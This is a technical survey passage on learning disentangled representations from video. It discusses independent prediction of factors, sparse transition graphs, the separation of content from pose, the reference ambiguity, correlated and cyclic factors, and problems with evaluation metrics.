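A classifier of frame pairs cannot draw anything. Whitney and Fergus (2019), in *Disentangling Video with Independent Prediction*, built separate prediction into a model that also generates video. They had presented the work at a workshop in 2017. Their model is a variational autoencoder that runs through a clip frame by frame, with a code made of several factors, each of them a vector. At every frame it does three things:

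1. A separate transition network for each factor predicts a Gaussian distribution for its next value from its present value.
2. The encoder looks at these predictions and at the new frame, and outputs its own distribution for all factors.
3. The decoder rebuilds the frame from a draw of that distribution.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the predictions. The divergence replaces the usual penalty towards a fixed prior and is in effect a prediction error measured in the code. If predicting factor 1's future requires information from factor 2, the penalty rises because factor 1's transition network cannot access that information. The 2016 gate limited how many components could change, regardless of whether the changes were predictable.

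One of the data sets was moving MNIST, in which two handwritten digits drift across the picture, pass over each other and bounce off the edges. While both digits move in straight lines, the sum and the difference of their positions also move in straight lines, so a code that blends the digits is just as predictable as one that separates them. The bounces make the separate code more predictable, because when one digit hits an edge, the sum and the difference both change course, and neither alone contains enough information to predict the change.

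The other data set was a video of Fifth Avenue in New York, which Whitney and Fergus recorded from above. For comparison, they trained the same model with one transition network for the whole code. They then estimated the mutual information between a factor's next value and its own present value, and did the same with another factor's present value. The comparison model's code isn't divided into factors, so they split it at random 20 times and kept the split with the largest gap between the two estimates.

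| Video and model | Information from own past | Information from another factor's past |
|---|---|---|
| Moving digits, two factors | 4.61 | 0.75 |
| Moving digits, undivided | 4.66 | 2.61 |
| Street, eight factors | 2.26 | 0.28 |
| Street, undivided | 2.08 | 0.38 |

On the digits, separate prediction cut the cross-information from 2.61 to 0.75. The street video result of 0.28 is weak evidence of separation, because the undivided model reached 0.38 even though it was not trained to separate anything. Whitney and Fergus explain that the average information between two parts falls as the number of parts grows. The total can still be large. Each street factor has seven others, and if their information does not overlap, together they provide seven times 0.28, or almost 2, which is nearly as much as the factor's own past provides.

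Predicting the factors separately did almost no harm to the model's quality. On the digits, the training objective (higher is better) was −2902 with two factors and −2896 without the division. On the street, it was 6830 with two factors and 6800 without.

The pictures are more informative than the numbers. Whitney and Fergus held all factors but one fixed and let that one change with the video. In the digit videos, one factor moved only a green three and the other moved only the red digit. In the street videos, several factors each moved a single car. These factors are whole objects, not individual causes such as horizontal position. The assumption that factors can be predicted separately does not determine how finely to divide a scene. A code that put both digits into one factor and left the other empty would also satisfy it, since an empty factor is easy to predict. The researchers set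 the number of factors, and on the digits the network happened to use both.

Emerson, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by Prediction*, use a factored predictor in a different way. Their model encodes two views of a scene with twin encoders, and a further network decides which factors changed between them. A learned table has one vector for every state of every factor. To get from the first view's code to the second's, the model adds up one displacement per factor:

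displacement of factor k = table(k, new state) − table(k, old state).

If the lamp moves from left to right while the pose stays the same, the pose's two entries are identical and contribute zero. The displacements also add up to the same sum in any order, so moving the lamp and then the head gives the same code as moving them in the reverse order. Training uses a single reconstruction loss, with no penalty on the statistics of the code.

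Emerson and colleagues tested the model on two standard image datasets, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. They measured how well its factors matched the true ones, how accurately it made single changes and how well it combined them. They describe disentanglement as a by-product of learning accurate transitions. Both datasets suit a table because every factor in them takes a limited number of values. However, a table with enough states could still merge two factors into one. For example, a single factor with twelve states could represent every combination of three lamp positions and four poses. The model also doesn't forecast in Whitney and Fergus's sense, because it infers what changed from both views.

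### When objects influence one another

Objects sometimes interact, so their futures cannot always be predicted separately. Cars brake for the car in front, balls collide, and a hand moves the cup it holds. Whitney and Fergus argue that most objects in a real scene do not physically interact with one another, which is true of most pairs at most moments. But in their own street video, the factor for one fast-moving car carried information about another car. When only that factor followed the video, the model erased a black car in the fast car's path, apparently because a car moving that fast should have a clear road.

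Interactions can make a model learn the wrong factors, as well as blur them. Suppose two cars influence each other equally, so that each car's next position, measured from its average, is 0.90 times its own present position plus 0.05 times the other car's, plus independent Gaussian noise of equal size. At each step, the sum of the two positions is then multiplied by 0.95 and the difference by 0.85, plus noise, and neither affects the other. A model that predicts each factor separately can fit these data perfectly, but its factors will be the sum and the difference instead of the individual cars' positions.

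Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, use a general version of this example to show that independence given the past is not enough. Instead of assuming that each factor's future can be predicted separately, they make the weaker assumption that the transition graph is sparse, so each factor may depend on a few others. An arrow from the robot to the ball means that the robot's past position affects the ball's next one. The method learns the factors and arrows together, favoring models with as few arrows as possible among those that fit the data.

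Their theorem for influences over time requires that every image determine its factors and that factors not influence one another within a single frame. The learned model must fit the data perfectly and have no more arrows than the true one. The strength of the influences must also vary enough with the situation. The two cars violate this last condition, because their influence strengths, 0.90 and 0.05, are the same in every situation. Preferring fewer arrows would even do harm in this case, because it would favor the sum and the difference, which need two arrows, over the individual cars, which need four.

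The theorem's guarantee depends on the pattern of arrows. The component for one factor can contain traces of a second factor only if everything that influences the first also influences the second, and the second influences everything the first influences. Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate their setting with a robot that can bump into a tree and push a ball, which can bounce off the tree.

| Object | Influenced by | Influences |
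|---|---|---|
| Tree | tree | tree, robot, ball |
| Robot | tree, robot | robot, ball |
| Ball | tree, robot, ball | ball |

The robot's component cannot contain the tree, because the robot's past influences the robot but not the tree. The tree's component cannot contain the robot, because the tree's next position depends on the tree's current position but not on the robot's. The same check rules out every other mixture, so all three positions are identifiable even though their futures are far from separate. Two balls that can hit each other are harder to separate, because they have the same influences and the same effects, so the theorem allows their components to stay mixed. Lachapelle and colleagues call this partial disentanglement, and their theory predicts which factors may remain mixed.

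The assumption that factors do not influence each other within a frame favours a high frame rate. Lachapelle and colleagues defend it by noting that causes take time to act, but they acknowledge that a low rate can violate it. If the robot pushes one ball into another between two frames, the robot seems to move both balls at once. In the experiments on slowness and sparse steps, however, recovery improved when the frames were further apart. A gap long enough for visible change may therefore be too long for the assumption to hold.

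Lachapelle and colleagues learn the arrows by training a variational autoencoder with a switch for each possible arrow and a limit on how many switches may be on. They test the method only on synthetic data.

*Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement* drops the requirement of few arrows. In its video generator, a recurrent network summarises the history of all moving factors, and a separate invertible function for each factor then turns fresh noise into that factor's next value. The factors may depend on one another's past in any way, as long as they are independent given that past. For n moving factors, the method instead requires 2n earlier values whose effects on the next values are linearly independent. Linear Gaussian influences, such as those between the two cars, again fail this condition because their effect never varies.

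### Arrows that exist only for a moment

A graph with fixed arrows describes collisions poorly. Five balls on a table rarely touch, but any two could collide, so the graph has to connect every pair. In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) let the arrows depend on the current state. They aim to recover hidden constants, such as the balls' masses, from recorded movements.

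The argument resembles the one about overlapping sets of unchanged factors. When balls 1 and 2 collide, both their masses affect the outcome, and a learner may not be able to tell the two apart. When balls 1 and 3 collide, the masses of 1 and 3 matter. Only mass 1 matters in both collisions, so it must have its own component. A single graph for the whole recording would connect every mass to every ball, so it would not show which masses affect each collision.

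Baumgartner and colleagues compared four decoders in four simulated systems, with eight training runs each. Where fixed arrows were enough according to the theory, the decoders with fixed and momentary arrows both reached an MCC close to 100 percent. With the five colliding balls, the decoder with momentary arrows consistently separated the masses, but the one with fixed arrows did not separate them at all. An ordinary transformer, which had no penalty on arrows, also did well on the balls but not in the other systems. All models predicted the movements about equally well, so one could not tell from prediction error which of them had separated the masses.

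The inputs were the objects' states rather than images, so the hardest part of the problem for video, extracting those states, was already solved. Still, the result suggests that a model with momentary arrows can learn from collisions, even though they violate the assumption that each factor's future can be predicted separately.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

No theorem yet establishes how inaccurate a learned code becomes when the model omits a few arrows. The nearest result, in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, concerns dependence within one observation. Its example is a chest X-ray, where the hidden factor is the state of a patient's lung cancer. The disease affects how deeply the patient breathes in, which in turn affects many regions of the image. The regions are therefore related even among patients in the same state, whereas earlier theorems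 assume they are not.

The paper measures the size of this violation and compares it with how clearly different hidden states can be told apart in the data. If the violation is small enough, the right space of factors can still be recovered exactly, and so can the individual factors if they are independent and have sparse effects on the image. Beyond that limit, the paper bounds the error in the recovered space by a quantity proportional to the violation. In its synthetic tests, a method that assumed the regions were unrelated recovered the factors much less well than one that modelled the extra dependence.

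The example of the two interacting cars suggests that separating factors by how they change over time may be more sensitive to small interactions. An influence of only 0.05 turned the best separately predictable code by 45 degrees, because the cars were otherwise alike and nothing else determined the axes. If one car had kept 95 percent of its own value and the other 85 percent, the same influence would have turned the axes by 22.5 degrees, and an influence of 0.005 would have turned them by less than 3. A small interaction therefore matters less when the factors' own dynamics differ more.

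## Lasting content and momentary pose

A car keeps its colour for the whole clip, so it is fairly easy to separate the colours of two cars from their positions, even if the cars influence each other so strongly that no method can separate one car's position from the other's. Many video models are designed only for this coarser division. They split the latent code into a content block for whatever stays the same throughout a clip, such as a person's identity or the texture of a wall, and a pose block for whatever varies, such as position, head angle and expression. If a lamp moves during the clip, its direction belongs to the pose block too.

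Separating lasting content from momentary pose is easier than giving each factor its own component. Any two frames of a clip share the same content, so learning this separation does not require knowing which factors changed or how many. The rotation ambiguity within a block also does not affect the separation. If the pose block stores the sum and the difference of lamp direction and head angle, it still contains all the changing factors without any of the lasting content.

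Separating content from pose is not full disentanglement. A user can transfer one person's pose and lighting to another person's face, but cannot change the lighting without also changing the pose. Under strict sparse change, different pairs of frames share different sets of factors, and a model can use the overlaps between these sets to separate the factors. Here every pair shares the same set, so the model has no basis for dividing the factors further.

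### Content from one frame, pose from another

Denton and Birodkar built a model of this kind, called DRNET, in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video* (2017). It has one encoder for content, one for pose, and a decoder that needs both codes. A training step uses a frame x and a later frame x′ from the same clip, a random number of frames apart:

1. The content encoder turns x into a code c, and the pose encoder turns x′ into a code p′.
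2. The decoder D combines the two codes to rebuild the later frame. The reconstruction error is ‖D(c, p′) − x′‖².
3. The content encoder also reads x′ and outputs c′. A similarity penalty, ‖c − c′‖², keeps content alike across the clip. Slow feature analysis minimises the same kind of quantity.
4. Another network, the discriminator, receives two pose codes and estimates the probability s that they come from the same clip. It trains on pairs from one clip and pairs from different clips.
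5. For two pose codes from one clip, the pose encoder receives the penalty −½ log s − ½ log(1 − s).

The last penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when s is one half and the discriminator does no better than chance. It rises to 1.20 when s is 0.9. The penalty is the same when s is 0.1, because a discriminator can be reliably wrong only if the pose codes contain information about the clip. Training two networks against each other in this way is called adversarial training. The procedure alternates between updating the encoders and decoder and updating the discriminator, holding the other side fixed each time.

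### What goes wrong without each term

Suppose a clip shows a woman in a red scarf turning her head from left to right. If any of the three loss terms is missing, the other two allow a code that doesn't separate her lasting appearance from her momentary pose.

| Missing term | What the remaining terms allow |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Both encoders output the same numbers for every frame of every clip |
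| Similarity | The content code records "red scarf, head left" |
| Adversary | The pose code records "red scarf, head right" |

Without the reconstruction loss, both codes could be constant. They would then be perfectly similar and reveal nothing about the clip, but they would be useless for describing a frame. Without the similarity penalty, the content code changes whenever the head turns. This doesn't make reconstruction worse, because the decoder can ignore the earlier frame's head angle in the content code. Without the adversary, the pose code can describe the whole later frame, so the shortcut problem returns.

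The adversary was the only part of the model that Denton and Birodkar removed to test its effect. They made clips from NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, by ordering the pictures of each toy by azimuth. Lighting and elevation stayed fixed within a clip, so both counted as content. After training, they fitted classifiers to predict the kind of toy from one of the two codes.

| Training | Accuracy from content code | Accuracy from pose code |
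|---|---|---|
| With adversary | 93.3% | 60.9% |
| Without adversary | 72.6% | 80.8% |

Without the adversary, the pose code identified the toy more accurately than the content code did, and it dominated the pictures when the researchers combined codes from different toys. The adversary reversed this, but the pose code still carried some content. A classifier could identify the kind of toy from it 60.9 percent of the time, while guessing among NORB's five kinds would be right about 20 percent of the time. One likely reason is that the discriminator was a small network trained to tell whether two codes came from the same clip, rather than to identify the toy, so it could miss information that a classifier later trained on labels can find.

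The pose code's small size also helps keep content out of it. In these experiments, the pose code had 5 or 10 components, while the content code had 128.

### Bouncing digits and walking people

To predict video, Denton and Birodkar kept the content code of the last observed frame and trained a recurrent network to predict only the next pose codes. On clips of two bouncing handwritten digits, the model received 5 frames and continued for up to 500, and the digits stayed sharp. Fixing the content code helps keep them sharp because errors in the predicted pose can misplace a digit without blurring its shape.

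The two digits had to have different colours so that the pose code could match each position to a digit without encoding the digit's shape, which would have revealed which clip the frame came from. With the same colour, the code could have encoded two positions but not which digit was at each. Both digits' positions still shared a single pose block, whereas Whitney and Fergus's separate predictors gave each digit its own factor.

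The test on real video used KTH, a set of clips of 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving or clapping in front of fairly plain backgrounds. Denton and Birodkar trained the model on 16 people and tested it on the other nine. Given 10 frames, the model generated up to 100 more. As the generated clips got longer, their quality, measured by the Inception score, fell more slowly than that of clips from MCNet, an earlier model that also separates content from motion. The Inception score is high when a classifier confidently recognises an action in each clip and the actions vary between clips. It does not measure whether the person is in the right place, and small errors in predicted speed added up to large errors in position. The pose codes also helped to recognise actions from few labelled examples, and they helped more than the codes of a similar model with a single encoder.

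The adversarial loss relies on the assumption that pose does not help identify which clip a frame came from. This assumption fails on KTH, because someone who is boxing in one frame is boxing throughout the clip. Two boxing poses are therefore more likely to share a clip than a boxing pose and a walking pose, and a heavily weighted adversarial loss would push the pose code to drop the difference between the two actions. This may be why Denton and Birodkar used a weight of only 0.0001 on KTH, compared with 0.1 on the other data.

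### A pose of 0.3 that means left or right

A model can satisfy every term of this training and still have the reference ambiguity, which Szabó and colleagues illustrated with mirrored cars. Suppose it uses these pose codes:

| True pose | Code for face A | Code for face B |
|---|---|---|
| Turned left | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Turned right | −0.3 | 0.3 |

A pose encoder could mirror its codes for two faces, so that 0.3 means left for face A and right for face B. The decoder can still rebuild every frame because the content code, which is unaffected, identifies the face. If both faces turn left and right equally often and in the same way, their pose codes have the same distribution, so the discriminator can't use them to tell the faces apart. It could detect codes that were typically twice as large for one face, but not mirrored ones. But copying A's pose code to B would turn B in the opposite direction.

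*Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2018), the published version of that work, proves that the ambiguity can occur whenever at least two poses are equally probable. The proof swaps the codes of two such poses for some objects but not others. The resulting pose code is statistically independent of the object, even though the rule that produces it depends on the object. No test of independence between the two blocks can therefore detect the swap, even with unlimited data.

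Two frames of one clip show the same content in different poses, so a model can be trained to give them equal content codes. A content code that stays the same across every pose cannot depend on pose. To guarantee that the pose code does not depend on content, the model must also be trained to give equal pose codes to different faces in the same pose. The pose code for "left" must then have the same value, such as 0.3, for every face.

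The pairs that Locatello and colleagues used in 2020 can provide this constraint, because a random subset of factors stays fixed in each pair, and that subset sometimes includes pose but not identity. The sorted batches used in 2015 provided the same constraint for lighting. Ordinary video clips don't provide it, because identity never changes within a clip.

Some methods alter a frame's appearance, for example its colours, and require the pose code to stay the same. *Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2024) warns that the choice of alterations then indirectly determines what counts as content. Recolouring also links only differently coloured copies of the same face, so it does not force two different people to share a convention for encoding pose.

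The ambiguity was less common in practice than the proof might suggest. Szabó and colleagues trained networks on rendered images and copied viewpoints between objects. Cars and motorcycles kept the right viewpoint, but some chairs came out flipped. Large boats could exchange viewpoints with one another but not with thinner boats. The researchers also saw no ambiguity with handwritten digits, cartoon characters, or photographs of birds and faces. They judged this from sample pictures, so there is no error rate. The boat results suggest that networks tend to use one convention for objects of similar shape, probably because they learn smooth functions, but not always for objects that look very different.

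### When content affects motion

Many methods encourage the two blocks to be statistically independent, but content often influences motion. Suppose small objects in a set of clips move 3 pixels per frame on average and large ones move 1 pixel. A pose code that records a speed of 3 then indicates that the object is probably small. If training penalises this dependence, the pose code must either omit some of the motion or stay partly dependent on content.

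Simon and colleagues instead let the dynamic code, their version of the pose block, record only what the content does not explain. A large object that moves at 1.2 pixels per frame gets the code +0.2, its difference from the average for large objects. The decoder knows the object's size from the content code and adds the average back. The dynamic code can therefore be independent of size even though speed depends on size. This also changes the result of a swap, because a small object given the code +0.2 moves at 3.2 pixels per frame, not 1.2.

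Their method works as follows:

1. An ordinary autoencoder, which the researchers train first and then freeze, turns each frame into a feature vector.
2. A content encoder estimates the lasting factors separately from each frame. The product of these estimates gives one distribution for the whole clip.
3. An invertible network called a normalizing flow combines the feature vectors with the content and converts them into dynamic codes. Training pushes these codes towards a distribution that is the same for all content.
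4. During training, the content estimates are in shuffled order, so the flow may process frame 1 with the content estimate from frame 7.

The shuffling serves much the same purpose as Denton and Birodkar's similarity penalty. If the estimate from frame 7 includes the head angle in that frame, the angle doesn't help with frame 1 and may be misleading. Information that all frames share remains useful. Since the flow is invertible, whatever the content code leaves out must go into the dynamic codes, and no adversary is necessary.

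Simon and colleagues prove that the content code captures exactly the lasting factors under several conditions, including unlimited data. They also describe the dynamic code as provably disentangled, but their conditions are too weak to show this. They require the dynamic code to be independent of content, and the two codes together to determine the clip. A code that rotates two independent Gaussian components of the motion by an angle that depends on identity meets both requirements, so the reference ambiguity remains.

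The researchers ran experiments on three data sets in which content restricts motion. In MPI3D, for example, the robot arm's path depended on the background light and its speed on the size of the object it held. They kept a clip's content code, replaced its dynamic code with a random one, and used a trained classifier to check whether the generated clip still had the original content. The table shows the percentage of clips that did.

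| Data | Lasting factor | Best earlier method | Simon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Object shape | 43.8 | 90.2 |
| Robot arm | Object size | 79.2 | 97.6 |
| Bouncing shapes | Shape | 74.3 | 99.0 |
| Cartoon characters | Body | 70.9 | 100.0 |
| Cartoon characters | Orientation | 33.3 | 99.9 |

The new method also has a frozen autoencoder and a flow, so the table compares whole systems. But on three data sets where content and motion were independent, the method was only about as good as the best earlier ones. On clips of facial expressions, for example, it preserved 84.3 percent of the expressions, compared with 85.7 percent for the best earlier method. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from how the method handles dependence between content and motion.

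The cartoon characters also show how much the division between content and pose depends on the data. A person would probably count the direction a character faces as part of its pose, but here it never changes within a clip, so it belongs to the content. If a factor changes in only a few clips, the model has to put it in the dynamic code for every clip. A lamp that moves in one clip out of a hundred counts as pose in the other 99 too.

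### Dividing the two blocks further

The 2025 benchmark *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* tests whether models can separate not only lasting content from changing content but also the individual factors within each. It compares six methods on six data sets: four of video, one of audio and one of air-quality records. The 3D Shapes clips, for example, have four lasting factors (floor colour, wall colour, object colour and object shape) and two changing ones (size and orientation).

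Before scoring a model, the benchmark must identify which components belong to which factor. One procedure trains a classifier to predict each factor from the whole code and checks which components the classifier relies on. Another swaps groups of components between two clips, decodes the results, and checks which factor changed. The score is an average of up to ten measures and lies between 0 and 1. Some measure how well a model can swap or resample one factor while preserving the rest. Others measure how neatly the code is organised, or whether lasting factors stay constant in generated video.

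The best method overall, SSM-SKD, comes from the benchmark's own researchers. For each clip, it fits a matrix that maps every frame's code to the next. One direction, which the matrix leaves unchanged, represents the lasting factors, and the other directions represent motion. The table compares its average scores with the best of the other five methods.

| Data set | SSM-SKD | Best other method |
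|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sprites (cartoon characters) | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| dSprites, changing size and rotation | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, changing position | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Melodies (audio) | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Air quality | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The two data sets with the lowest average scores are not video, but the averages are not fully comparable. The three measures of constancy apply only to video, and most models score highly on at least two of them, which raises the video averages. The air-quality score includes only the three measures of how the code is organised. The air-quality factors also overlap by definition, since the month determines the season, so no code could give each factor an independent component.

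The averages can also hide poor separation. Modularity, one of the ten measures, tests whether each group of components affects only one factor, which is close to the definition of disentanglement. No method except SSM-SKD averaged more than 0.26 on it. SKD, the older method that SSM-SKD builds on, came second at swapping individual factors (0.69) but last on modularity (0.14). A model can therefore make many swaps correctly even though its code is still quite entangled.

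Real video rarely comes with labels for its factors, so the researchers also tested automatic labelling with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model describes the differences between pairs of clips, and a language model groups these descriptions into factors and lists possible values for each. The vision-language model then assigns a value to each clip. On 100 samples from VoxCelebOne, a set of interview clips showing talking faces, its labels agreed with human labels as follows:

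| Factor | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Sex | 100% |
| Background | 92% |
| Hair colour | 84% |
| Hair style | 81% |
| Lighting | 72% |
| Shirt colour | 63% |

On Sprites and 3D Shapes, the six methods ranked almost exactly the same with automatic labels as with true labels. Both datasets consist of simple rendered scenes, though, and the lower agreement on lighting and shirt colour suggests that rankings on real video would be less reliable for such factors.

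The models are the larger obstacle for now. When the researchers trained SSM-SKD on the talking faces, its reconstructions were blurry, and an attempt to change only a person's sex also changed the background. They report similar limitations in all the existing methods. They suspect the cause is the autoencoders that most of these methods use, because autoencoders tend to lose image sharpness when they are made to separate factors better.

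### Evidence from monkeys and chicks

Experiments on animals suggest that brains also use temporal contiguity, the closeness of views in time, to learn which views show the same object. Li and DiCarlo (2008), in *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, recorded from neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Whenever an object appeared at one chosen location, the researchers replaced it with another while the monkey's eyes were moving towards it. According to MIT News, a neuron that responded more to sailboats than to teacups began to do the opposite at that location, but not elsewhere. This took only one or two hours of exposure, without any feedback to the monkeys. The monkeys could already recognise objects, so the experiment shows that temporal contiguity can alter this ability,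 but not that it creates it. Newborn chicks provide better evidence on that question, because researchers can control everything they see from hatching. Wood and Wood (2018), in *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects*, raised chicks with objects that changed either smoothly or abruptly, and concluded that chicks need smooth changes to learn to recognise an object from different viewpoints. An earlier experiment, *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, likewise found that chicks raised without smooth motion were worse at recognising objects. These studies concern the recognition of lasting identity, which requires only an invariant code, so they do not show whether the animals also represent pose separately.

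## Factors that move together, go in circles or look alike

Most guarantees for frame pairs assume that the factors vary independently, that each one is a number on a line, and that every frame determines all their values. Many ordinary factors violate at least one of these assumptions.

### Factors that move together

When a car drives towards a camera and passes to one side of it, its image grows and slides outwards at the same time. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and 3 metres to the side. At a distance of 20 metres, its width in the image is 1.8/20 = 0.09 and its sideways position is 3/20 = 0.15, in units of the camera's focal length. At 18 metres they are 0.10 and 0.167. Both have grown by 11 percent, and width and position change together in every pair of frames taken as the car approaches.

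When an object's distance changes, a code with a component for distance would change only in that component, so a preference for sparse change favours encoding distance over encoding size and position in the image. Distance may well be the better description, but a benchmark that treats image size and position as the true factors would score the code as entangled.

Klindt and colleagues found such dependencies in natural video, but removing them did not clearly help SlowVAE, their sparse-step model. They call this result preliminary.

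Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied the problem under controlled conditions. Their example is a collection of photographs in which tall people tend to have long feet. Suppose height and foot length are Gaussians with variance one and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. After rescaling, they match the standard prior of a variational autoencoder exactly. A code that keeps height and foot length apart cannot match it, and the mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood of a picture by at least

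−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51.

Träuble and colleagues prove in general that if the true factors are dependent and the model's prior treats its components as independent, only an entangled code can fit the data perfectly. An entangled code fits as well as a disentangled one when the factors are independent and better when they are correlated, so training on correlated factors favors entangled codes.

They trained 4,260 models to see how much this matters. In each data set, they made one pair of factors follow a line, with some scatter. To score each model, they linked every factor to every component, weighting each link by how much a predictor of the factor relied on the component. They then removed links, weakest first, until the two factors were no longer connected. A higher score means the factors are harder to separate. The table gives averages for models trained on single images.

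| Correlated pair | Strong | Medium | Weak | None | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large only on Shapes3D. On the other two data sets, the models separated the factors less well to begin with, so there was less separation to lose. Ordinary disentanglement scores, averaged over all factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger, so a user who relied on them could miss the problem.

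On Shapes3D, the strongly correlated factors typically ended up in two components. One changed size and angle together along the line, and the other changed them across it. A model trained without any large objects at small angles could still encode and rebuild them. The two components therefore kept the information about both factors, which explains why a few labels help so much in separating them. A linear regression from the components to the factors lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. Linear regression can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20.

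Training on paired images worked even better and required no labels. Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE, the averaging method of 2020, on Shapes3D pairs in which exactly one factor changed. If that factor was one of the correlated two, its new value still followed the correlation, so it usually changed only a little. The models separated the factors much better than before, often with a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs in which a change could break the correlation, gave similar results.

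This is an impressive repair, but it does not extend to the approaching car, whose size and position change together in every pair. In these experiments the factors' values were correlated, so large objects tended to appear at large angles, but the two never changed together within a pair. All the paired experiments also used Shapes3D, on which Ada-GVAE comes close to full separation anyway.

Theories of factors that influence one another over time don't fully cover the car either. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) lets each factor depend on the past values of all the others, but requires the new values to be independent given the previous frame. The car violates this condition if the driver may brake or accelerate, because its new size then helps predict its new position even when the previous frame is known. *Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement*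 mentions a later method, IDOL, that allows factors to influence one another within a single frame if the transitions are sparse.

### Factors that go in circles

If an encoder stores the angle of a camera circling a parked car in a single number, that number must either jump at some angle or have the same value for two opposite views. The camera returns to its starting view after 360 degrees. If the number changes continuously, so does its value at the current angle minus its value at the opposite angle. If this difference is 0.4 at 0 degrees, it is −0.4 at 180 degrees, because the same two views have traded places. Somewhere in between, the difference must be zero, so the two opposite views there have the same value.

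A sine and a cosine together avoid the jump, but *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) identifies a difficulty that extra components cannot remove. Its simplest example is a picture of three pixels in a row. A shift moves each brightness value one place to the right, and the last value wraps round to the front. A disentangled code would have a position part, which takes the same three values for every picture, and a content part, which a shift leaves unchanged.

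The black picture (0, 0, 0) looks the same after every shift, so its position part would need three values at once. Excluding that picture hardly helps, because (0.001, 0, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0) are almost identical, yet their position parts must be as far apart as those of two bright dots. The encoder's output therefore has to change abruptly near black. The same happens near any picture with a symmetry. If one corner of an equilateral triangle has a tiny mark, turning the triangle 120 degrees barely changes the picture but must change the code for its angle a lot.

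Bouchacourt and colleagues prove that no continuous encoder can make this division for all possible images. The result covers any finite set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as shifts by whole pixels with wrap-around. It rules out only encoders that are perfect on every image, including images no camera would record, and they acknowledge that it does not show how hard a good approximation would be.

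Experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues suggest that it is fairly hard to confine rotation to a few components of a model's representation. Three kinds of variational autoencoder mostly captured the rotation of handwritten fours in one component, but failed when the data included all ten digits. A supervised model was given the angle of every turn and had to represent rotation in its first two components while keeping the rest fixed. On 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced the shape with a different, more stereotyped one. The researchers can't rule out that a larger model would do better.

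They propose to let each transformation act on the whole code. If f is the encoder, they ask for an operator ψ such that

f(turned picture) = ψ(f(picture)).

One method divides the code into blocks with one entry for each step of a full turn, and ψ shifts the entries of each block cyclically by one place. With three steps, a block goes from (5, 2, 1) to (1, 5, 2), then to (2, 1, 5) and back to (5, 2, 1). The block (0, 0, 0) doesn't change, so it can represent a black picture, which looks the same after every rotation, and the encoder doesn't have to be discontinuous.

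The model can learn this from image pairs without knowing the angle between them. It encodes both images, compares the codes at every possible shift, and gives the best-matching shifts the most weight when it rebuilds the second image from the first image's code. With a linear encoder, this worked almost as well as training with known angles. The learned operator turned shapes clockwise where the true turn was anticlockwise, but this difference in sign is harmless.

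Every component of the code may change when the object turns, so the code is entangled by the usual definition, and a user cannot read the object's angle from any one component. The method separates the factors in its operators, with one for each kind of transformation. This lets a user turn an object by one step without altering its shape, much as with a latent action. The method also needs a finite number of steps, and the theory covers only movements within the image plane. When a chair turns in depth, some of its parts become hidden, and the picture no longer contains the information needed to turn it back.

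### Shapes that look alike

A square turned by 100 degrees looks exactly like one turned by 10 degrees, but the dSprites data set gives the two pictures different rotation labels. Four angles are equally consistent with each picture of a square, so even a perfect encoder could predict the right label from the picture only a quarter of the time.

SlowVAE and several other models sensibly gave the same value to pictures that look the same. When Klindt and colleagues plotted the component that best matched rotation, it rose and fell in waves. A full turn produced one wave for the heart, two for the ellipse, which repeats every 180 degrees, and four for the square.

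The mean correlation coefficient penalises this code. It compares the ranking of the component's values with the ranking of the labelled angles, which rise steadily from 0 to 360 degrees. For a perfect sine wave, the highest possible rank correlation falls with the number of waves:

| Shape | Waves per turn | Highest rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1 | 75% |
| Ellipse | 2 | 38% |
| Square | 4 | 19% |

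These are the best cases, but the correlation is zero for all three shapes if the wave starts at its crest. SlowVAE causes some of the loss, because a single wave takes the same value at two angles of the heart. A second component could resolve this, but it would not count toward the MCC. The rest of the loss comes from identical pictures having different labels.

A drawback of the waves is that the same change in the component turns a heart four times as far as a square, so copying a rotation from one shape to the other gives the wrong angle. The scheme also benefits from having only three shapes in the data. If the data included every shape between a heart and a square, the number of waves would have to change at some point, and the code would have to jump or lose the angle there.

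Categories cause a similar scoring problem. SlowVAE separated the three shapes more clearly than permutation-contrastive learning did, but got a lower correlation because it arranged them in a different order from the labels. Klindt and colleagues suggest taking the best score over all orders of the categories. This is practical for three shapes, which have only six orders, but not for the 183 types of car in Cars3D.

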